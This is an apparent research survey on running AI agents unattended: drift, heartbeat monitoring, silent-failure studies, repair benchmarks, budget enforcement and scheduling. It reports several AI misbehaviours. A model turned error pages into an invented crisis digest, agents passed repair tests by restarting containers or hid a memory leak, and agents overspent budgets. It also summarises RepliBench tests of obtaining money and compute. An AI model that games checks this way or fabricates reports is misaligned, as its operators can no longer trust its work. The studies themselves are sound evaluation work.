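An agent that has worked well for weeks can fail even though nobody has changed it, because the things it depends on change. For example, an access key may expire after 90 days, a payment company may rename a column or move its download page, or a software update may alter a default setting. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) lists such changes as the reason an agent's stored procedures go out of date. Memory can prolong the problem, since a note on how to call a tool remains after the tool has changed. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the share of invalid notes grows over time unless the system tracks which version of a tool each note describes, and few systems do.

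Many changes are harmless, so an alarm for every change would be of little use. The nightly run may fail if the payment company changes the agent's download address, but not if it moves its help pages. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* therefore proposes testing the assumptions behind each procedure. Every afternoon, the shop's harness could download one past day's charges and confirm that the key works, the "amount" column exists and the total equals the known figure. A failed test also shows which assumption to correct, so the agent doesn't have to rewrite the whole procedure.

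### Configuration drift

Jobs can also drop out of the schedule, and settings can depart from what the owner wrote down. Engineers call this configuration drift: the system as it runs no longer matches the system as someone declared it. The agents in *RIVA* (2026) look for drift by comparing a written specification with what they find on the live system. If D is the set of jobs that the shop has declared and R is the set that the server will actually run, then

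missing jobs = D − R

unexpected jobs = R − D

Missing and unexpected jobs can both go unreported by error messages. A missing job writes no log, and an unexpected one, such as an old refund script that nobody removed, may run without errors.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a daily analysis job in a personal-assistant service that never ran. The developers had written, tested and deployed the job and entered it in the service's register of jobs, but nobody had added it to the server's schedule, and the checks that should have caught the omission had bugs. Wu then built software that compares the register with the live schedule at every audit. At first it only raised alerts, but after a week without drift it was to start correcting the schedule itself. The automatic correction created a duplicate schedule entry that came back three times. Audits are now allowed only to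 report differences.

### Heartbeat checks

An agent that has crashed cannot report the crash, so a night without alerts could mean that the agent ran without errors or that it never started. A heartbeat check lets the owner tell the difference. Whenever the harness finishes a piece of work, it records the time in a file or sends a short message to another service. A separate program checks the latest record and raises an alarm if it is too old.

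Suppose the harness sends a heartbeat every hour, and the checker allows 15 minutes' grace and looks every five minutes. If the agent stops just after its 2 a.m. heartbeat, the next one is due at 3:00, the grace period ends at 3:15, and the alarm goes off by 3:20. In general,

longest delay = heartbeat interval + grace period + checking interval

which here is 80 minutes. Without a heartbeat, the owner in the earlier example discovered a 2 a.m. breakdown at 11.

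The heartbeat should be sent when the agent finishes its work, because a timer running beside the agent will keep sending heartbeats while the agent is stuck. Even then, a heartbeat shows only that a run finished, so a run that left 30 charges out of a summary would still produce one.

The checker can fail as well. In Wu's service, a monitoring script crashed on a malformed character and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. An independent job can now check the age of its heartbeat file. Alarms also need a route that doesn't depend on the component they report on. When the service's messaging gateway went down, three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter suppressed both alert channels, a second mechanism logged a warning without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Gateway alerts now travel by a different route.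 The whole service runs on one Mac, and a power cut would also stop a checker on that machine, so the shop should run its checker somewhere else.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one service

Wu's study covers eight weeks of that personal-assistant service, from 9 April to 2 June 2026. The service connects language models to WhatsApp and Discord and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which draw on the user's notes to write daily digests. The developers had protected it with 4,286 unit tests, which test small pieces of code, and 827 governance checks, which test whether the system follows written rules. Wu included every incident that reached the live service, went on for a time while all automatic indicators showed no problem, and ended with a full investigation. There were 22, which Wu sorted by how the error escaped notice:

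| What hid the error | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The environment behaved unexpectedly | 1, plus 6 lesser events | A messaging app folded messages longer than about 4,000 characters, which changed what the user saw |
| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A function looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| Software swallowed or diluted the error | 5 | A model provider's free quota ran out, but the alert said only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
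| A model turned the error into a false story | 4 | An error page became an invented industry crisis |
| Someone skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool was blind | 8 | The daily analysis job never reached the schedule |

The invented crisis began with one malformed character in text that the service had collected. The character broke a request to a language model, and an error page came back. A logging function wrote the error to the same output stream that the next program read as data, so the store meant for findings from the user's notes filled up with lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". Another model, which was supposed to find themes connecting the findings, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a website for sharing AI models. The service sent this to the user as a routine digest.

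Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". The model built an answer on faulty data, as agents have done in controlled tests, but the original fault lay several programs upstream. The most important repair was a single change, sending log messages to a separate stream. Wu also added instructions against inventing facts, but treats them as a last layer of defence. In another incident, a system alert ended up in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with invented instructions for changing the Mac's privacy settings.

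The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 60-day failure, macOS was blocking a backup to an external disk because a scheduled program had started it. Wu tested and rejected six other explanations over several weeks. macOS also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the software recorded as normal. In the 13-hour failure, the agent wrote "task complete" in HEARTBEAT.md, inadvertently using a filename that the service reserved for control signals. The model then answered every message with only an acknowledgement code. The gateway deleted the code before sending the reply, so the user received nothing, although every component worked as designed.

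A person found about 70% of the failures by noticing something odd in the service's output, such as a shallow digest or one that never arrived. Unit tests found almost none, partly because of how Wu chose the incidents, since a bug that a test catches never becomes a silent failure. Detection took ten to a hundred times as long as repair, and both count as downtime, so faster repairs would hardly have improved this service's availability.

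Wu also found that the governance checks would have prevented none of the first 15 incidents and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The developers added new checks after each incident, and Wu judged that these would at least partly block a recurrence of 13 of the 15 (87%). That figure is an assessment of the checks, not a count of repeat failures they stopped. Wu also discovered that 67 older checks had tested nothing for months because they ran an empty piece of code and passed every time. This came to light when Wu deliberately broke the system to see whether a new check would fire.

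All of this comes from one service with one unusually attentive user. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which had also helped build the service and draft the paper, and no outsider repeated the classification. The study covers only silent failures, so it can't show what share of an agent's failures are silent. It also leaves out silent failures that nobody has found yet, some of which may have lasted longer than 60 days.

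Larger collections of incidents exist, but they cover related subjects. Wu cites a study by Ranganathan and colleagues (2025) of 156 severe incidents in services that run language models. Such services tend to fail visibly. Cemri and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,600 records of agents working in groups, but on benchmark tasks rather than in service.

### Agents that repair running services

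After an alarm or a person detects a problem, an agent may be able to fix it. Several benchmarks test this in site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The tester installs an application made up of many small services, such as an online shop, and sends it artificial traffic. Then the tester breaks something and gives an agent access to the logs, measurements and controls.

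The tests differ in what they accept as a repair. Two benchmarks from 2025, AIOpsLab and ITBench, set the pattern. As Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, describe them, AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench passes it if the alert has cleared. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, point out that an agent could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems with a simple loop that restarts containers, which clears the alert and leaves the defect in place. They and Fu and colleagues built stricter tests, as did Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*:

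| Benchmark | Faults | What counts as a repair | Best repair result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | 90 problems, from wrong settings to failing disks | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | 78.5% of runs |
| Incident-Arena | 20 problems in a chat system, a shop and business software | The service stays healthy under traffic, and the fix is durable, safe and within the agent's permissions | About 65% of runs |
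| SRE-Marathon | About 60 overlapping faults in an hour | The symptom clears, and stays clear, before the test removes the fault | 2.4% of faults |

ITBench is also still used as a test of diagnosis alone, in which agents study saved logs and alerts and name the components at fault. At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, according to a post on Hugging Face. In late November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 56.2%.

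**Repair without correct diagnosis.** On SREGym, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of both diagnosing and repairing a failure, at 60.7% of runs. Agents also repaired 22–62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed, depending on the agent and the conditions. They did so either by applying a familiar remedy to a familiar symptom or by trying fixes until the symptom went away. This worked less well on 13 problems of kinds that older benchmarks lacked. Without background disturbances, the three strongest agents diagnosed and repaired 58–64% of problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, but only 15–28% of the new ones. When a failing disk caused occasional read errors, the agents blamed the application's code, and none proposed checking the disk.

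**Stopping at the right time.** Incident-Arena tested newer models in 3,000 runs of up to an hour each. After the agent declares the repair finished, the test keeps traffic running for three minutes. It then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent left protected data intact. GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of runs on average across its reasoning settings, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. The test has only 20 tasks, so the gap is too small to rank the two models.

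Agents usually found the first correct step within minutes. In 1,638 of the 2,967 runs with usable records, they took every action in the reference solution, but 672 of those runs still failed. About half of the 672 failed because the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for instance while a backlog was still draining or duplicate records remained. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, often because the agent made a further change that undid its success. Agents that made no more changes after a complete fix passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for agents that kept making changes. If all 672 runs had passed, the success rate across the 2,967 runs would have been about 58% instead of 35%. More reasoning helped only a little. For the eight models with five comparable settings, going from the lowest to the highest raised the pass rate from 39.2% to 43.8% and more than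 doubled the cost per run.

SRE-Marathon comes closest to testing continuous service. The harness starts the agent every two minutes with its saved files and all the alerts so far, but doesn't tell it when a fault begins. About six faults are active at any time, and each lasts 4–12 minutes before the test removes it. For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point for linking it to the right alerts, another third for also finding the cause, and the last third for also making the repair.

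The best setup scored 41.3 out of 100, nearly all of it for linking alerts and finding causes. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second with 33.5 and had the highest repair rate, 2.4%. In 7 of the 19 setups, users got worse service than if nobody had intervened. These results probably understate what agents can do, because Tian and colleagues used cheaper models (Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna) and a deliberately heavy load. One agent took 16.7% of faults from alert to repair when there were five per run, 6.7% when there were ten, and none when there were about sixty, although the shorter runs also differed in other ways.

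Keeping notes on past repairs may make later ones faster. SIGOPS's *The Long Game* describes an agent system from the University of Washington that writes a report after each incident and consults it when something similar happens. On SREGym, these reports cut the average time to repair by 38%. But the reports came from an earlier run of the same benchmark, so the agents had already seen the same problems. In real service, such reports can go out of date, and an agent that trusts an old one may investigate a cause that no longer exists. The system also sometimes made a service appear fixed by breaking an unwritten rule, for example by raising a memory limit to hide a leak.

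### Repairing oneself

In these benchmarks, the agent works from outside the broken system. Its own model and harness are working, and in most of the benchmarks someone has told it that there is a problem. An agent that maintains itself may have none of these advantages. If the shop's account with its model provider lapses, the agent has no model to diagnose the fault, so ordinary code has to alert someone. An outside agent can also easily try restarting a service, but an agent that restarts itself interrupts its own repair.

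Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested separately whether agents notice failures and whether they can repair them. Each agent writes a program that does a recurring job without calling the model each time, along with checks that should flag trouble. In one of the five jobs, the program compiles a daily report from AppWorld's simulated apps, much like the shop's nightly summary. The researchers changed something in the program's environment, such as the meaning of a service's reply, and recorded whether the checks raised an alarm when the program failed. After each failure, they also called the agent back to repair the program, without telling it what had changed.

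The checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed 52–89% of failures in four of the five jobs, with the highest miss rate in the daily report. In the fifth job, a survival game, they caught all eight failures. In the three jobs where the researchers measured repairs, Codex, once called, fixed 161 of the 169 failures that had raised no alarm. When the researchers replayed the deployments with a perfect repairer that acted only on the program's own checks, it recovered almost none of the lost value.

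Outside checks did much better where the outcome was visible. A rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number missed only 7–9% of failures in three jobs. It could not work for the daily report, because the program had no way to detect whether its report was correct. For that job, Codex's checks missed 95% of failures under the standard instructions, but none of 122 after the researchers explained that a broken check was the only thing that would call it back. Three models with downloadable weights still missed 84–100% after the same explanation. The shop's owner could give an agent that explanation at no cost. In this experiment, though, the agent was repairing a program it had written, and its own model and harness stayed intact.

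*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that comes closer to examining itself. It covers 23 days, 19 of them operating days. Ordinary code supervises each part of the agent's software and restarts any part that crashes. This code handled 714 model timeouts and several crashes without a person's help. Of the agent's 3,797 tool calls, 138 (3.6%) failed. At the start of each work cycle, the harness also gives the model a short summary of the agent's condition, including overdue jobs and recent failures.

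On 15 March 2026, the agent noticed that its detailed records from the previous day were missing, although the totals had survived. It wrote a bug report suggesting that the software kept these records only in memory and never marked finished cycles as complete. In response, the developers fixed how the software saved the records. On 28 March, when the operator asked how it was doing, the agent found cycles that had made tool calls but still appeared as "pending", with no tokens used. It traced this to the last step of record-keeping, where the developers had missed a kind of bug they had already fixed elsewhere. The diagnosis took 56 seconds and five tool calls.

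In both cases, the model could investigate without the broken part, and people made the repair. Brady chose these episodes as illustrations and did not measure how often the agent's diagnoses were right. On 5 April, a bug made the agent's safety filter reject every reply, even single-word acknowledgements. The agent correctly identified the filter as the cause in its log but could not tell the operator in a reply, so the operator had to find and fix the bug.

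## Managing money, tokens and computing

An agent that recovers from every fault will still stop if it runs out of money. Each night, the shop's agent consumes model tokens, paid tools such as web searches, computing on a rented server, storage for its notes, and time. Token use is easy to underestimate because the harness normally resends the whole conversation with every request to the model. Suppose the agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and notes, and each of its forty calls adds 1,000 more. Over the night, the model receives

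40 × 5,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 980,000 tokens

If the agent needs eighty calls on a bad night, it uses about 3.6 million tokens, 3.6 times as many as it uses for forty calls. Providers often charge less for repeated text, which reduces the extra cost but doesn't eliminate it.

Staying within a limit, spending where it helps and earning enough to cover costs are separate abilities. An agent that does nothing stays within any limit, and one that spends wisely can still lose money if its customers pay too little.

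### Limits in the prompt and limits in the harness

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, collected from public problem reports on open-source projects. One user lost about $2,150, and another spent $235 in four days. The full catalogue has 110 entries, including requests for missing budget features. The largest group, with 27 entries, involved retry loops. Khan chose the projects partly because users had complained about costs, so the catalogue shows that overspending recurs but not how common it is.

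Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose giving each run a contract with seven parts. The shop's might look like this:

| Part | What it sets | Example for the nightly run |
|---|---|---|
| I | Inputs | Yesterday's orders and charges |
| O | Output and its minimum quality | A summary with complete totals |
| S | Permitted tools and skills | Order database, payment service, email |
| R | Resource limits | 1.5 million tokens, $3, 80 tool calls |
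| T | Start time and duration | 2 a.m., four hours |
| Φ | Conditions for success | The totals agree and the email has gone out |
| Ψ | Conditions that end the run | Any limit reached, or the owner cancels |

The harness can put the resource limits in the prompt, enforce them itself, or both. A limit in the prompt helps the agent plan, for instance by skipping optional checks when little money is left. But it works only if the model follows it, and a model stuck in a loop may not. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded a stated token budget when it was tight.

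Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a limit of this kind, a running countdown of tokens that the model can see. The guide calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and warns that a model may refuse a task or stop early if the countdown starts too low. The countdown is also a poor measure of cost, because it counts each piece of text only once, even if the harness sends it many times. On the shop's normal night, it would fall by about 40,000 tokens while the harness sent 980,000.

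To enforce a limit, the harness adds up what the agent has used and refuses further requests once the total reaches the cap. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar cap that works this way. The service checks the total between requests, so the request that takes the total past the cap still finishes. In a demonstration in Avilla's *Budgets* (2026), a market-research agent had a cap of 10 cents. It paused at 12 cents, after eleven tool calls and before writing anything. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent continued from where it stopped and finished at $1.83. The job cost about 18 times the original cap, so owners should measure what ordinary runs cost before setting one.

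A cap may also cover less than the owner expects. Anthropic's cap covers model tokens, web searches and running time, so the shop would need a separate limit on the refunds its agent pays out. On a scheduled job, the cap applies to each run, so a cap of $3 a night allows $90 over 30 days. Docker's *Budget*, a guide to a similar feature, explains that the feature's counters reset when the server program restarts. If it restarted twice in one night, the shop's agent could spend three nights' allowance.

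Many frameworks limit the number of steps an agent takes rather than what it spends. Khan tested three such limits on an agent caught in a retry loop, along with two tools that add up the cost after each call. All five let the agent overspend in all 30 runs. In a related test, step limits let spending reach almost 14 times the cap, because some models write much longer answers than others.

Khan's own software never overspent in those 30 runs. Before each call, it reserves a high estimate of the cost, refuses the call if the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, and afterwards releases whatever the call didn't use. A four-line counter using the same estimates worked equally well for a single agent. The default estimates reserve four to six times the actual cost, so the software may refuse calls that the agent could afford. The method is less dependable with reasoning models, whose providers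 may bill for hidden reasoning beyond the output limit that the estimate assumes.

Ye and Tan tested contracts on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. Agents with a contract were limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision and got regular updates on what they had used, while agents without one had six rounds and no token limit. Contracts cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

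The token limit probably contributed nothing to this saving. The standard deviation with contracts was only about 3,200 tokens, so none of the 70 runs can have used more than about 30,000. The saving must have come from the limit on rounds, the updates, or both.

### Sharing a limit among sub-agents

An agent can split a job among sub-agents. If the shop's agent starts ten and each receives its own $3 limit, together they can spend $30. Ye and Tan therefore require that the sub-agents' budgets bᵢ add up to no more than the parent's budget B:

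b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

One proposal is to hold back 10–15% of the budget as a reserve and return unused money to a common pool. In 50 research jobs, each with three sub-agents, the harness never allocated more than the total budget. But one agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the harness halted it. Agents can exceed their allowances even when the allocations add up correctly, because the harness can measure a call's token use only after the call ends.

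Docker and Anthropic use a single shared budget instead. This avoids leaving money with a sub-agent that doesn't need it, but sub-agents working at the same time can all spend the same money. Khan gave three sub-agents a shared budget of 60 units and one call each, with each call costing 23 units. In all 30 trials, all three checked the balance before any had recorded its spending, so together they spent 69 units.

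The usual remedy is a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. With a lock, the sub-agents did not overspend in any of 30 trials. However, each call had to reserve 31 units, so only one of the three sub-agents could run. When Khan raised the budget to 100 units and divided it equally, all three ran and again spent 69 units. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the problem arises but not how often it would arise in practice.

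*Agent libOS* (2026) extends reservations to several levels of sub-agents by charging each expense to the agent that incurs it and to every agent above it. If an interrupted call's usage is unknown, the software charges the full reservation as a precaution, since the provider may bill for a call whose reply never arrived.

### Spending where it helps

An agent can stay within its budget and still waste money, or save money by giving up on work it could have done. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents buy help only when they need it. Each of the 304 tasks has a budget, and each action has a price in abstract units: 18 for a local search, 22 for reading a document, 70 for a wider web search, 260 for a deep-research tool and 520 for help from a person.

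In one task, the agent has a budget of 480 units to find out which comics brand a song from a 1977 album refers to. The local documents don't contain the answer, so the agent must pay for deep research. In another, it has 90 units to find out who introduced a 14th-century system of notation, and the answer is in a local document. Other tasks require choosing between a cheap and an expensive model, or stopping because the question has a false premise. To pass, the agent must answer correctly, consult the evidence and stay within budget.

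The benchmark puts 222 tasks in an "upgrade" group, where the agent often has to pay for more, and 82 in a "save" group, where it should not. It defines

economic consistency = min(success rate on upgrade tasks, success rate on save tasks)

One scripted agent, which always bought the expensive option, passed every upgrade task and 12.2% of save tasks. Its average over all tasks was

(222 × 100% + 82 × 12.2%) / 304 = 76.3%

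The average looks good only because most of the tasks are in the upgrade group, as the economic consistency of 12.2% shows. If the group sizes were reversed, an agent that always saved could pass all 222 save tasks and fail all the others, which would give it an average of 73% and a consistency of zero.

In practice, the measure is better at detecting agents that always buy than agents that always save. In the upgrade group, 53 tasks (23.9%) need only the cheap model, and a script that always chose the cheap option succeeded at exactly that rate. Its consistency was therefore also 23.9%, slightly above the 22.0% of a script designed to take the budget into account. The scripts could read the correct answer once they had chosen a suitable action, so their scores don't measure how well real agents find answers.

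Three of the seven real agents chose their actions from the price list:

| Agent | Average success | Economic consistency | Mean cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 24.0% | 7.3% | 207 | about 860 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.4% | 6.1% | 268 | about 1,540 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 3.6% | 97 | about 2,490 |

GPT-5.4 had a low mean cost but spent the most per task passed, because it often gave up or guessed. On questions that a cheap search could answer, Claude Sonnet exceeded the budget 74% of the time and Gemini 99%. The other four agents, which were coding tools with Claude and GPT models, reached 45–54% consistency. The benchmark did not record which priced actions they chose, so those scores measure accuracy more than cost control.

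Wu and colleagues then varied the budget to see whether agents took it into account. On the 115 tasks that required deep research, the necessary steps cost about 322 units. GPT-5.4 bought deep research in none of these tasks with a budget of 202 units, in one with 370 and in three with 644. It made no tool calls in 64–79% of these runs, so it may have been giving up early rather than judging the price too high. On the 72 questions that a cheap search could answer, Gemini's use of deep research rose from 1.4% with a budget of 90 units to 19.4% with 480.

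The choice of harness affects costs too. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compared two complete agent systems, OpenClaw and the smaller NanoBot, both using the older model GPT-4o mini. On 23 tasks with detailed measurements, each system fully completed six. OpenClaw took 2.98 times as long on average and used 19.44 times as much memory at its peak. Its median peak was about 2,900 megabytes, compared with 136 for NanoBot. This difference could determine what size of server an owner has to rent.

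The two systems completed the same number of tasks only within that set of 23. On the full set of 100, OpenClaw completed 31 and NanoBot 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Each system had one attempt per task, and their settings and tools differed, so it's unclear which part of OpenClaw used the extra time and memory. NanoBot also used less partly because it failed sooner. On 18 of the 23 tasks, it did at least as well as OpenClaw with less time and memory, but both systems failed ten of those 18.

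### Earning enough to cover costs

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give a break-even condition for an agent that pays its own running costs. Over a chosen period, such as a month, its expected revenue must satisfy

E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries

Inference is the cost of running the model, cloud covers computing and storage, and retries covers the money wasted on failed attempts. As an invented example, suppose an agent writes product descriptions for other shops and sells 300 a month at $2 each:

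| Monthly item (invented figures) | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $600 |
| Inference | −$310 |
| Paid tools | −$90 |
| Server and storage | −$60 |
| Transaction fees | −$20 |
| Profit before retries | $120 |

One attempt at all 300 descriptions costs $400 in inference and tools. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the agent retries until it succeeds, then

C_retries = $400 × (1/s − 1)

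At a success rate of 90%, retries cost $44 and the agent makes a profit of $76. At 70%, retries cost $171 and it loses $51. It breaks even at about 77%. These figures assume that the agent notices every failure. If it delivers bad descriptions without noticing, it saves on retries but may have to refund customers.

The condition also omits people's time. If someone spends ten minutes a day restarting the agent, at $20 an hour, that adds $100 a month in labor and turns the $76 profit into a $24 loss. An agent can break even on average and still run out of money while waiting for customers to pay.

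Qu and colleagues observed in April 2026 that no comprehensive benchmark measured both revenue and operating costs. A test that counts only completed jobs would give the agent the same score whether its retries cost $44 or $171. Trials in which agents run businesses come closer to measuring both, since they record profits and losses.

Safety researchers have also tested whether agents can obtain money and computing. RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes simplified versions of tasks such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing from a cloud provider. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

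Those averages include other skills, but the strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing. The report covers models released up to October 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that success on the simplified tasks doesn't guarantee success in real conditions. Buying computing once is easier than earning enough to pay for it every month.

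## Waiting, scheduling and acting on time

An agent in unattended service spends most of its time waiting. If each of the shop's forty nightly calls takes 15 seconds, the agent works for only ten minutes a day. Most tests leave out the waiting. In a long coding task, for example, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so a slow agent can earn the same score as a fast one. In service, customers dispute charges and prices move whether or not the agent is checking, and the right action may be useless if it comes an hour late. Constant activity doesn't help when the agent has to wait for an event. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of concert tickets, which don't go on sale any sooner if an agent keeps reloading the page.

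### Three ways to wake an agent

A model runs only when the harness calls it, so something has to determine when the next call comes. Suppose the shop's agent finishes its nightly work at 2:10 a.m. At 11:20 that morning, the payment company posts a notice that it will stop paying the shop unless someone confirms the shop's bank details within four hours. The next summary is due at 6 a.m. the following day.

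The agent could choose how long to sleep. If it sleeps until 2 a.m., the summary will be on time, but it will miss the deadline in the notice by more than ten hours. If it sleeps for two hours at a time, it will find the notice at 12:10 p.m., three hours before the deadline. That takes about twelve wakes a day, and one badly chosen sleep can leave the owner without a summary.

Alternatively, the agent could write a small watcher program before it stops. It checks the payment company's notices every five minutes and calls the model if a new one contains "payout" or "suspend", or when it's 2 a.m. The program then calls the model by 11:25, and the checks use almost no compute because they don't use the model. But if the notice says only "Action needed on your account", the program ignores it.

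With a schedule, software outside the agent, traditionally cron, starts it at fixed times, such as every six hours from 2 a.m. The agent starts work on the summary even if it has forgotten that one is due. It finds the notice at 2 p.m., with 80 minutes left. If the payment company had allowed only two hours, the agent would have been too late.

An owner can combine these methods. OpenClaw's *Automation*, a guide to that agent system, recommends a fixed schedule for a report due at 9 a.m. sharp and a looser check every 30 minutes for an inbox. The choice of scheduling software also matters. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes a group of coding agents that sometimes stopped silently when they had to keep their own loops running. Moving the scheduling into the operating system reportedly ended the problem, though the description gives no failure counts.

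Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers all three methods, but schedules that belong to a single session have limits. They expire after seven days, don't make up for missed runs, and can start a daily job up to 30 minutes late. For work that has to run reliably, Anthropic recommends schedules that it hosts itself.

### What each check costs

More frequent checks allow faster reactions, but every model call rereads the whole context. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that rereading text the provider had already cached made up as much as 73% of the cost of long sessions. Caches also expire, sometimes after five minutes, so checking less often can cost more. Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens of context and makes one call per check. At the prices Park and colleagues paid for Claude Opus 5.5, reading the context costs about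 2 cents if it is still cached and 44 cents if it isn't. Checking every 4 minutes 45 seconds would cost about $7 a day, and checking every half hour about $21. Starting each half-hourly check with only 5,000 tokens of fresh instructions would cost about $1 a day.

A smaller model can also decide when to call the large one. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for assistants that offer computer users unprompted help. It takes 11 milliseconds per event and was better than language models at identifying when help was useful. Adding it to an otherwise identical system raised the average F1 score by 3.2 points across 14 language models. F1 combines precision, the share of an agent's actions that were right, with recall, the share of opportunities it caught. Training the small model required labelled examples of when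 to help, which a small shop is unlikely to have.

### Weeks of replayed events in ReLiveGym

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the three waking methods over simulated weeks. Its test environment replays news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts from March 2026 onwards, after the tested models' training data ends. The agent can look up only what was public at that point in the replay, and the simulated clock moves only when the agent waits. At the start, the agent learns the scoring rule, the end date and its budget. The run ends if it spends the whole budget. Code scores each action and its timing against the historical record.

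The researchers tested eight fairly cheap models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus, with three to six runs per combination of model, task and method. These are the average scores over all eight models, where 100 is perfect:

| Task and length | To earn credit, the agent must | Sleep | Watcher | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout news, 4 weeks | Predict a sudden price move on a betting market up to 24 hours ahead | 10 | 9 | 12 |
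| Forecasts, 31 days | Keep accurate probabilities on 60 questions | −7 | −3 | −20 |
| Resolution, 45 days | Say when the news has settled a question, with one claim per question | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Popularity, 30 days | Pick Reddit posts that will get 50 comments in a day, within six hours of posting | 33 | 34 | 27 |
| Daily digest, 30 days | List ten popular posts from the day before | 92 | 92 | 99 |
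| Price check, 14 days | Report three prices every hour, despite outages at the exchanges | 68 | 88 | 85 |
| Company filings, 2 months | Enter each filing in a web form before the stock market next opens | 28 | 50 | 55 |
| Broker account, 14 days | Place protective orders within two hours of a trade and answer demands for funds within four | 54 | 47 | 63 |

A forecast score of zero is what an agent would get by always giving the average rate at which such questions resolve as "yes".

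Schedules worked best for the digest and the filings, which are routine jobs. Agents using the sleep tool sometimes skipped whole days of filings. On the price check, a watcher could fetch and report the prices without calling the model. GPT-5.6 Terra's watchers got every report right and cost an average of 23 cents over the two weeks. Schedules hurt the forecasts. Scheduled agents woke most often and kept pushing their probabilities towards 0 or 100%, so many ended up confident in the wrong outcome.

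Scheduled agents had an advantage in this comparison. Jin and colleagues set a minimum schedule for each task, which the agent could add to but not cut back, so a person had already made some of the decisions about timing. A shop owner can also set a minimum schedule, but the scores don't show that agents are good at setting their own.

Results also varied widely between models. On the popularity task, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 65 with a watcher and 19 with a schedule, while Qwen3.7-Plus scored 26 with a watcher and 39 with a schedule. On the broker task, Jin and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage for schedules over sleeping, but the advantage is uncertain because four of the eight models in their results table did better with sleeping.

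Regular checks are also a poor way to prepare for an event with a known date. One betting market was on whether 2026 would pass without a cut in US interest rates, and its price fell at 13:41 on 6 March because of a jobs report. In one scheduled run, GPT-5.6 Luna woke at 12:05 and predicted a rise. In a run with the sleep tool, GPT-5.6 Terra decided at midnight to wake at 13:40 because the report was due, and predicted the fall one minute before it began. Agents planned around the report in four runs with sleep or a watcher and in no scheduled runs, although scheduled agents could have added a one-off wake.

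### Why repeated runs differ so much

Among the five strongest models on each task, Jin and colleagues found that the largest source of differences in score was always variation between repeated runs of the same model with the same waking method. On the price check, the standard deviation between repeated runs was 27.5 points with sleep, 17.5 with a watcher and 4.7 with a schedule. Scores varied least with a schedule on six of the eight tasks. One good month from an agent that sets its own wake-up times is therefore weak evidence of how it will do the next month.

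Some runs went wrong after a good start. In one daily-digest run, Claude Haiku 4.5 with the sleep tool worked normally for a week and then slept for three weeks. On the last day it tried to deliver all the missing digests, although its instructions called for one a day. A schedule would have woken it, but waking an agent doesn't guarantee that it will do its task. One scheduled agent decided to wait until the comments had settled and missed its deliveries. Another, on the popularity task, did nothing each time it woke.

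Other runs never corrected a bad initial schedule. On the popularity task, agents with the sleep tool usually picked an interval at the start and kept it all month. A Qwen run that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5, compared with 38 for runs that woke every six hours. Credit for a post falls steadily to zero over six hours. If posts arrive evenly and the agent recommends them as soon as it wakes, the longer interval cuts the average credit per post from 50% to 25%. That explains only part of the gap, so the agent probably also chose worse posts.

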